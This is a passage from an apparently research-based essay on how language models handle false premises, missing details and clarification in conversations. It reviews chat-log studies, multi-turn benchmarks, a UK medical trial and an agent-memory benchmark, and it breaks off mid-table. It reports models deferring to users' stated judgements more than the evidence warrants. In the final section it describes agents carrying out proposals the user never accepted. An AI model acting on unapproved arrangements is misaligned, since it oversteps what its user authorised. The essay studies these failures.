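Accommodation is normal among people, and conversation would be tedious without it. When Ana asks an assistant to "move the signing to the afternoon", she presupposes that there is a signing, that it isn't already in the afternoon and that she has the authority to move it. The assistant may be unable to check any of this, and she is far better placed to know. Patients are also better placed to know much of what they report about themselves. Some deference to users is therefore reasonable. But Atwell and Alikhani, whose research Northeastern University describes, found that models shift towards a user's stated judgement more than the evidence warrants and make more errors as a result.

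Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared plain answering with methods that look for false presuppositions. They scored the replies from 1 to 5, where a high score meant clearly correcting a false premise if the question had one and not attempting a correction if it didn't. The methods that did best on questions with false premises tended to do worst on sound questions.

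They also read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. They therefore calculated each method's overall score as

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions.

At these weights, a method has to gain almost seven points on false-premise questions to make up for each point it loses on sound ones (0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7). None of the methods did, so plain answering scored highest overall.

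This is a good reason not to add a crude checker to every conversation, but it doesn't justify leaving serious mistakes alone. The formula gives a needless correction the same weight as an uncorrected falsehood. If a chatbot wrongly contradicts someone about a skin check, that person loses a little time and patience, while the family in the lymphoma example might give up on treatment. Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law than in their sample.

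Many of the needless corrections come from poor fact-checking, so a better checker would reduce them. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected at least 93% of the false premises but accepted no more than a third of the true ones. On simpler facts, with web search, it accepted 76% of the true premises and still rejected 94% of the false ones. A model could also object only to premises that affect the answer. Bob could ignore the mistake about the martini because nothing depended on it, but a mistake about the cause of a cough could lead to the wrong treatment.

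If the premise is uncertain, the model can state it as a condition: "If the enalapril is causing your cough, your doctor could switch you to another drug." The patient still gets her answer, and she can see from the "if" that the cause isn't settled.

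## What chat logs show about assumptions and misunderstandings

The patient who asked about her "enalapril cough" stated her premise, but more often users leave out something the model needs, such as who will read an email, and the model has to ask or guess. Logs of everyday conversations show how often models guess and what users do when a guess is wrong. The main studies cover OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024 and Claude in the spring of 2026, so only the latest study comes close to describing current assistants.

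### Why models learned to answer instead of asking

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, started from 300 conversations between people. In each, one person had the role of an expert: someone giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charitable donation. Whenever the expert was about to speak, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message instead. They then compared the two messages, using GPT-4 to label three kinds of grounding act:

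- a clarification, which asks what the other person meant;
- a follow-up question, which asks for more about what they said;
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see".

Averaged over the three, GPT-3.5 used 77.5% fewer than people did. In the emotional-support conversations, 28% of the human experts' messages asked a follow-up question and 3% asked for clarification, compared with 11% and none for GPT-3.5. In one, someone was sad that their friends were upset about their leaving for a new job. The human supporter asked whether they were happy about the job, while GPT-3.5 wrote that it could understand why they felt down and began to reassure them. (The gap in acknowledgements is partly an effect of length. A message counted only if it contained nothing else, so "I see" followed by three paragraphs of advice earned no credit.)

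Shaikh and colleagues then looked for the cause in how developers train chatbots. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of reply a rater chose over another. The researchers put Mistral 7B, a small open model, through both stages and saved ten versions during each. Supervised fine-tuning had no effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched the places where people used them. Preference training made the match steadily worse for all three acts, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.89. Other small models, trained on preferences collected from people, also used 7–12% fewer grounding acts after preference training, depending on the method.

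The training data may explain why. In the preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Raters who judge a single reply usually prefer a complete answer to a question, because the question would help only later in the conversation. A model trained on many such choices learns to write as if everything it needs to know were already common ground.

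Preference training is a plausible cause of presumed common ground, but it didn't make every grounding act rarer. In the Mistral experiment, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. More consistently, the acts no longer came where a person would have used them. Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't restore the timing either. When the researchers tried this with GPT-3.5, it asked about 50% more follow-up questions than people did, still often in the wrong places.

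### Who asks and who corrects

In real use, the person at the other end can object. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied two sets of chats with OpenAI's models. One was WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations, and the other came from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn with acts from three groups:

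| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Advancing** | Next turn | The model writes the email Ana asked for |
| | Acknowledgement | "I see" |
| | Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" |
| **Disambiguating** | Clarification | "Is this for the client or for Ben?" |
| | Overresponse | The model adds a second version and advice on writing emails |
| **Addressing a failure** | Repair | "I meant the signing, not the payment" |
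| | Reformulation | Ana words her request differently |
| | Restart | Ana opens a new chat and tries again |

The two kinds of conversation differed most in how much the assistant wrote and how often the user had to correct it:

| | Chats with a model | Dialogues between people |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant's turns that clarify** | 2% | 2% |
| **User's turns that clarify** | 6% | 3% |
| **Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for** | 45% | 5% |
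| **User's turns that repair** | 18% | 3% |
| **User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant** | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues stress that the models clarified only a third as often as their users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified rarely, in just 2% of their turns, but they had less need to because their tasks were narrower and their users seldom had to correct them. The models' users had much more to correct. The models also seem to have written longer responses instead of asking questions. If Ana doesn't say whether an email should be formal, a model can write both versions and let her choose, which spares her a question but gives her more to read.

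Failures also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns addressed a failure (a first turn can do so if it restarts an earlier chat). After such a turn, the user's next turn also addressed a failure 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe early failures as compounding, and an uncorrected misunderstanding may well cause others. But a request that is hard for the model will also fail repeatedly, even if each attempt starts afresh. The figures don't separate these explanations, so we can't tell from them how many failures an early clarifying question would have prevented.

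To test whether models ask questions when they should, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to forecast the user's second message from the first one alone. If the forecast was a repair or a clarification, they assumed that the first message lacked something regardless of the assistant's reply, so the assistant should ask for clarification. If the forecast was that the user would build on the answer, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. For the remaining messages, it should just answer.

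The seven models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% on the benchmark, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three responses. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question, but on only 2% of the others. They behaved almost exactly like a model that never asks anything, which would score about 25% because about a quarter of the messages need no question.

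The scores are a weaker guide to how often a model should ask. The benchmark's expected response to both "I need to remove a heart" and "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question. Nobody could answer the first without knowing more, but most people asking the second would be better served by a list of common causes, after which they could say which one sounded familiar. The forecasts are also uncertain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the forecasting model scored 0.61, although the benchmark keeps only messages that it forecast correctly and with high confidence. A model that follows these forecasts can score far higher (prompts based on them raised Llama 3.1 8B to 54%), but may still ask questions that users don't want.

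### Problems that users don't mention

Repairs reveal only the misunderstandings that users notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for the ones users miss in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies between April 2023 and May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 63% of the conversations contained a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user reacted to one failure and missed another.

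Potts and Sudhof sort the unnoticed failures into types. The most common was the walkaway, in which the user leaves without getting what they needed. The other two in the top three were the confidence trap, in which the user accepts a confident but wrong answer, and the silent mismatch. In a silent mismatch, which is a form of false common ground, the assistant pursues a different goal from the one the user had in mind, but the reply is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it.

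The 79% figure partly reflects how people used the service. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message, received one reply and left, so the log contains no reaction from them, whether they were satisfied or annoyed. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no visible reaction, so a company that looks only for complaints will still miss many misunderstandings. Potts and Sudhof work at the company Bigspin AI and recommend their categories for monitoring AI products, so they may have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

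To update their results, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message conversations and had four newer models write replies: GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The share with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies.

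More useful is what happened to particular faults:

| Fault | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering without clarifying** | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| **Making an assumption without saying so** | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| **Giving more than the user asked for** | 17.2% | 27.9% |

Answering without clarifying was the most common of the ten faults whose rates changed the most. Sonnet did it about half as often as the older models, but it also gave people more than they had asked for. It may have asked more questions or covered more possibilities in one reply. These would help users in quite different ways, since only a question lets them settle what they meant before the model does the work.

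### Friction with Claude in 2026

The best evidence on users' reactions to a newer model comes from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and gave the researchers only grouped results. Anthropic (2026) says it could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings. The sample excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude works as an agent.

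Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. They use the word for anything that slows a user's progress, including a misread request, a wrong answer, a link that Claude couldn't open or a long series of clarifying questions. Half is therefore not the rate of misunderstanding. The causes give a better idea of that:

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
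|---|---|---|
| **The user left something out and Claude misread the request** | 42.0% | About 21% |
| **Claude alone, mostly through limited abilities or invented information** | 38.6% | About 19% |
| **The user alone, nearly always by leaving something out** | 19.4% | About 10% |

An omission by the user thus played a part in roughly three out of ten conversations. In the first row, both parties assumed too much. The user thought some detail was obvious, and Claude treated its guess as what the user had meant.

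In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to resolve it, most often with a repair such as supplying a missing file or correcting the misunderstanding. Repairs led to a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for attempts to find out whether there was a misunderstanding. Among the narrower strategies, the most successful were challenging Claude's reasoning (81.5%), asking for something simpler (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording the request worked less well, with unproductive outcomes in 19.8% of cases for simple rewording and 40.4% for rewording after removing an image.

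Users who correct the model identify the wrong assumption, while users who reword a request leave the model to work out what has changed. That probably explains some of the difference, but users also choose a strategy to suit the problem. Someone who can challenge Claude's reasoning already knows a good deal about the subject, and rewording a request can't supply a picture that Claude needs to see. The labels also add to the difference. They count friction as productive if it "leads to clarification", so a user who asks a clarifying question and gets an answer has nearly met the definition already.

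These results seem to contradict those of Potts and Sudhof, whose users mostly gave no sign of trouble. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Users can't act on a mistake they haven't noticed, and friction is easiest to detect when they have noticed one. If Claude gave a convincing wrong answer and the user thanked it, a labeller might see no friction. The Stanford figures are therefore better evidence of how people handle the problems they notice than of how many they miss.

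Surfacing can be useful. Topics where friction was both common and often productive, such as software debugging and designing a brand's identity, made up 33.0% of all topics but 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. People often can't specify such work in advance, and a first attempt shows them what they have left open. As with the tentative description of the ice skater, a rough draft can take less joint effort than a long list of questions, if the draft is easy to make and the user checks it. But Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, goes too far in calling the friction in general "a sort of creative tension", because users learn very little from some of it, such as a link that won't open.

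*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) compared more and less skilled users in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, all with OpenAI models. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and the least skilled in 24%. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled, and the most skilled more often recovered at least partly. They also took on harder tasks, which partly explains their higher failure rate. However, a model rated each user's skill from the same conversation and counted refining requests and questioning answers as signs of skill. Users who reacted to failures were therefore bound to look skilled, so we can't tell from these results how much anyone would gain from learning to push back.

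### When a model labels the conversations

No team could read hundreds of thousands of chats, so every one of these studies relied on a model to label them:

| Study | Who wrote the replies | Labeller | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaikh and colleagues on simulated messages** | Mainly GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Against people's labels for a tenth of the conversations |
| **Shaikh and colleagues on WildChat and Bing Chat** | OpenAI models | GPT-4o-mini | Against people's labels for ten dialogues from each dataset |
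| **Potts and Sudhof on unnoticed failures** | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations |
| **Shao and colleagues on friction** | Claude | Claude | Against people's labels for ten WildChat conversations per question |

Potts and Sudhof report that their two labellers agreed 94% of the time about whether a conversation had failed. Three models first marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as "the user corrects the AI". The labellers then judged from a list of these signals, without seeing the conversation. When they worked from the conversation instead, they agreed 86% of the time. Two labellers who read the same list will tend to agree even if the list is wrong, so their higher agreement doesn't show that their judgements were more accurate.

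Agreement was much weaker on the fault that matters most here. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The labellers agreed 63% of the time on answering without clarifying. They would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance, so kappa was only (0.63 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.21. Kappa was 0.10 for giving more than the user asked for. The models evidently had no consistent standard for when an assistant should have asked, and people might not agree either. The fall from 39.5% to 21.7% may be real, but neither number is a reliable estimate of how often a question was needed.

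A labeller may also miss mistakes that it would make itself. Potts and Sudhof say that Opus 4.6 could reliably detect failures by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it was far more capable. It had no such advantage over GPT-5.4 or over its own replies, so the apparent drop in failures may be partly due to errors it didn't recognise.

In the Stanford study, Claude Haiku 4.5's labels at first matched the researchers' own only 56% of the time, on ten WildChat conversations per question. The researchers rewrote the questions until every label matched, but a match on ten conversations doesn't show that the wording would suit others. Nobody could read Claude's conversations to check for errors there, and Anthropic reports that some questions in its programme worked well on WildChat, where people chat more casually, but produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

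Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor, which could inflate the measured amount of friction. The tool's published accuracy figures cover conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour. The appendix also recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, because the tool groups open-ended descriptions differently on each run. Shao and colleagues used fixed categories to decide whether friction was productive, but open-ended descriptions for its causes and for users' responses. A second run could therefore easily reverse the order of the two largest causes, which are only 3.4 percentage points apart.

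## Tasks whose details reach the model in pieces

Chat logs can't show how many failures come from details that users left out, because a hard request may fail however fully the user states it. An experimenter can separate these causes by giving a model the same task twice, once complete and once with the details spread over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated user in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Models that handled the complete tasks well did much worse when the same details arrived one at a time. In a medical trial led from Oxford, real people supplied the details and often left out something the model needed.

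### A maths problem in five messages

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces that carried a single fact. A language model proposed the cuts and reworded the pieces to sound conversational, and two of the researchers checked every set. One problem is about Jay, who is making snowballs:

| Message | What the user reveals | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
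| **1** | The question: how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | None |
| **2** | The fight is with his sister | None |
| **3** | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| **4** | He needs 60 | 3 hours |
| **5** | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

By the end, the model has every fact in the original problem. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

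GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing one that suits the conversation. Nobody tells the model under test that more details are coming. The model can ask a question, discuss the problem or answer, and if it answers wrongly, the user supplies another piece. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the pieces run out. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues point out that the best answer in a conversation counts, so the model gets several attempts instead of one.

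### Good at their best but erratic

Laban and colleagues ran 600 instructions through 15 models, ten times in each condition. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the details came one at a time. Rewording explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces in one message, as a list, kept 95.1% of their original performance. These are the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

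| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing a Python function** | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| **Querying a database** | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| **Giving commands to other software** | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| **School maths** | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| **Writing a caption for a table** | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| **Summarising documents** | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

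In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the instruction was split into only two messages. But neither did worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences hardly affect the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer to Jay's problem. Models therefore seem to have trouble when a later message should make them revise their earlier work.

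The same model could succeed in one run and fail in the next. To measure this, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a good run and a bad one. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability, not ability. However, the aptitude measure favours that conclusion. On a task with a right or wrong answer, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets the full 100 for aptitude, the same as one that always succeeds. The results therefore show only that when a task's details arrive in pieces, models can often solve it in at least some runs.

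### How a guess outlives the missing detail

Suppose a model answers "three hours" after the fourth message, assuming that no snowballs melt. When the user says that they do, the model should start again. But it might instead adjust its answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This calculation uses the new fact but keeps the three hours from the earlier guess and omits the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

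Llama 3.1 8B made a similar mistake in a problem about pastries whose correct answer was 85,000 calories. In its first reply, it described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the real details correctly as they arrived, but it also kept updating the pastries it had made up. By the end it was no longer answering the original question, and it gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone instead of the total.

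Laban and colleagues found signs of this throughout the experiment. Models' answers grew longer with each attempt, as if they kept adding to old answers instead of replacing them. Even the correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when the details came in pieces, compared with 668 when the model got the full instruction at once.

Models also did worse when they answered early. On the Python and maths tasks, they averaged 30.9 if they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 if they waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the harm. A conversation stops once the model is right, so if the researchers measured progress by the messages actually sent, a correct first answer would always count as late.

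These guesses may persist partly because the model is mistaken about what is common ground. When the user responds to "three hours" with another detail and no objection, the model could take the rest of its reasoning as agreed. But this simulated user carries on regardless, since it is described as lazy and instructed not to be proactive or ask questions, so any agreement the model infers from its reply is false common ground.

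### Lost ability or a misread user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models remain just as capable but misread what the user wants. When a request is incomplete, a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would mean. That is a reasonable policy for a model that developers have trained to be helpful, but it fails anyone whose intention differs from the typical one. Liu and colleagues split performance into two parts:

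chance of a good reply = sum, over everything the user might mean, of (chance that the model infers that meaning × chance that it then replies well)

In a repeat of four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, with the pieces in a logical order, GPT-5.2 scored 91.1% when given full instructions and 48.5% when given them in pieces. If, with instructions in pieces, it still succeeded 91.1% of the time when it understood the user and always failed when it didn't, it understood the user about 53% of the time (0.485 / 0.911).

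Liu and colleagues then added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. Another model compared failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks and wrote a short list of rules to guide the mediator.

| | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
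| **GPT-5.2** | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking** | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The paper reports an average of 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%. The mediator recovered about 60% of the performance each model had lost. A tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

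This is good evidence that models can do the tasks once someone has gathered the details into one request. It is much weaker evidence for a gap between typical and individual users, because the experiment had only one kind of user, always played by GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues also argue that some of the information is missing from the conversation, but here the user supplies every piece unless the model succeeds sooner, and models do well when given the same pieces in a list.

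The mediator's rules suggest a simpler explanation. One has the mediator collect the facts the user supplied and ignore the assistant's replies. Another has it assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. Both rules stop the mediator from treating the assistant's guesses as common ground, the fault Laban and colleagues described.

Liu and colleagues go further, claiming that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap on their own. They argue that models of every size lose roughly 60% of their performance. But in Laban and colleagues' results, models lost about 40% and kept about 60%. Training also helps more than Liu and colleagues' argument implies. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training based on its own answers to complete instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on tasks given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. *Mitigating Lost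 in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a rise from 62.6% to 75.1% after training a model to wait until it had enough information to answer.

### What would decide between them

Different experiments could test the three possible causes:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model builds on its own guesses** | Keep the user's messages but replace the model's replies with "OK, go on" | Performance recovers |
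| **The model misjudges this particular user** | Give the mediator this person's past conversations, or a stranger's | Only the person's own conversations help |
| **The model has trouble using a long exchange** | State the complete request at the end and leave the earlier messages in place | Performance stays low |

Laban and colleagues' results already provide some evidence on the last of these. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it saw the same pieces as a list in a new chat. The final message contained all the details, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the score. But that exchange also included the model's own wrong answers, so this result can't show whether the model had difficulty with long exchanges or relied on its old guesses.

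*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with users who withdrew or replaced parts of a request. Telling models exactly what the user finally wanted improved their results, but they still did worse than when they received a single complete request. Misreading the user therefore explains only part of the loss, and the earlier conversation continues to interfere even when the model has the right request.

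Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to gather everything they have told it into a summary, then start a new chat with that summary. This leaves the model's old guesses behind, as long as the user checks that the summary doesn't include any of them.

### Newer models

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy fell only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost just 10–20% on Python tasks.

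Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the experiment to factual questions that require several documents. They tested ten models, each with several search tools and with none, and scored each answer out of 100 for its overlap with the correct one. With the search tools, GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the ten, lost 5.4 points when the clues came one at a time, while Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7. Unreliability rose by 47% on average, less than half the increase Laban and colleagues found.

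Here, rewording the question lowered scores more than spreading it over several messages. Without a search tool, models lost 4.0 points on average, 2.5 from rewording and 1.5 from spreading. With a simple keyword search, rewording alone lowered scores by 11.7 points because conversational phrases made poor search terms, but repeated searches during the conversation recovered 5.2 points. Some failures that look like a model losing track of the conversation may therefore come from a search tool returning the wrong documents.

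*ToolTurns* (2026) uses a different design, in which each follow-up is a new request that depends on the conversation so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the grader couldn't see evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that reused it. Newer models' scores seem to drop less on some kinds of task, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the task.

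### A medical trial with real people

Laban and colleagues' simulated user is given exactly the facts that matter and eventually reveals them all, but a sick person may not know what is relevant or when they have said enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults.

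Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each describing a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

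Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

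| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone, with the full scenario** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Model in conversation with a participant** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **Participant's final answer** | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition than any of the groups with a model, with odds 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while people who used them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

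The scoring may explain some of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to be counted correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the scoring can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

### What people left out and what models left unasked

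The table shows two losses. First, relevant conditions came up less often in conversation than when the model had the full scenario, which suggests that participants didn't tell it everything it needed. Second, many participants failed to adopt the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

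Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine conversations, the model didn't elicit any more information. A doctor would have interviewed the patient, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The researchers don't report how often the models tried to do this, but models in everyday chats rarely ask for clarification.

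Participants also shaped the conversation in ways that can't happen when the model receives the complete scenario. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. One withheld information in order to check the model's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another case, better questions alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

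The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its figures don't describe current models. A newer model might ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly. But higher scores on scenarios given in full wouldn't show that it does either, since the models in the trial already recognised a relevant condition in about 95% of those scenarios.

### Simulated patients and real ones

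Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o as the patient. It received the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers told it to use everyday language and to behave as if it had no medical knowledge.

| | Real participants with a model | Simulated patients with a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
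| **Chose the right course of action** | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario did not predict how well real people would do, so a developer couldn't use them even to find the scenarios that cause the most trouble.

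Simulated users don't always make a model look better than it is. Laban and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end. But that user also never objects to a wrong assumption, while real users often do, and some participants in the medical trial steered the model away from its mistakes. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, so the 39% loss can't serve as an estimate for ordinary conversations. The simulation is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions and finding out why they fail.

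### Why complete questions miss the failure

The writer of an exam question knows the answer and includes the details needed to find it, while a patient has to select those details without knowing the answer. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for the matching scenario succeeded.

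The exam tests only whether a model can find the right answer when given the relevant facts. For the patient to benefit, the model must first get those facts, and the patient must then recognise the right advice among its suggestions. A test could cover both steps by starting with the patient's first complaint, revealing other symptoms only when the model asks about them, and scoring what the patient decides to do. Real people would still have to play the patient, because GPT-4o was poor at predicting what they would say.

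## Agents that remember a proposal as an agreement

The patients in the medical trial consulted a model once, but a personal assistant may work for the same user for months. Many of these assistants are agents, models that can act through tools such as email and a calendar. An agent usually relies on a memory system, software that takes notes on each conversation and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. If the notes include a proposal but not whether the user agreed to it, the agent may wrongly treat it as agreed and act on it.

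Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting its user, and a pitch arrives weeks later. The assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, but ask first if the user moved on to something else without answering. Knowing that the user dislikes sales pitches isn't enough reason to decline without asking, because someone can dislike them and still want to see who is writing.

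Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difference in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They reviewed 34 earlier benchmarks that depend on past conversation and found that none tested whether a model acts only on what the user accepted in an earlier session.

### One proposal, five histories

The benchmark has 160 scenarios: 80 about preferences, 40 about tasks the user might delegate and 40 about conventions. In each, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and a later event raises the question of whether to follow it. Chen and colleagues placed the scenarios in invented histories of 18 conversations spread over two to five months. Each scenario comes in five versions, which makes 800 tests.

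In one scenario, a friend from painting class invites the user to an open house. The assistant says that it will accept, and that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free.

| Version | What happens next |
|---|---|
| **Accepted** | The user says, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." |
| **Ignored** | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans |
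| **Limited** | The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class |
| **Revised** | The user agrees, but later tells the assistant to ask before replying |
| **Never proposed** | The assistant doesn't suggest the arrangement at all |

Months later, a colleague invites the user for birthday drinks. The assistant should accept the invitation directly if the user accepted the arrangement, and ask first if the user ignored it. The main measure, Sensitivity, is the share of such pairs in which the agent gets both decisions right:

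Sensitivity = (1 / number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of (s_accepted × s_ignored)

Here s_accepted is 1 if the agent acts after the user has accepted the proposal, and s_ignored is 1 if the agent asks after the user has ignored it. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent that always acts has an s_ignored of 0, and an agent that always asks has an s_accepted of 0. Because the two values are multiplied, both agents score zero.

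A second measure, Contextual Selectivity, does the same for the limited version by pairing an event inside the limit, such as another invitation from painting class, with one outside it. Chen and colleagues also measure false common ground directly, as the share of ignored proposals that the agent carries out anyway.

### Acting the same way in both histories

Chen and colleagues tested four models, each with four memory systems, with the full transcript of all 18 conversations, and with no history. These are the scores for Sensitivity:

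| | No history | Full transcript | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
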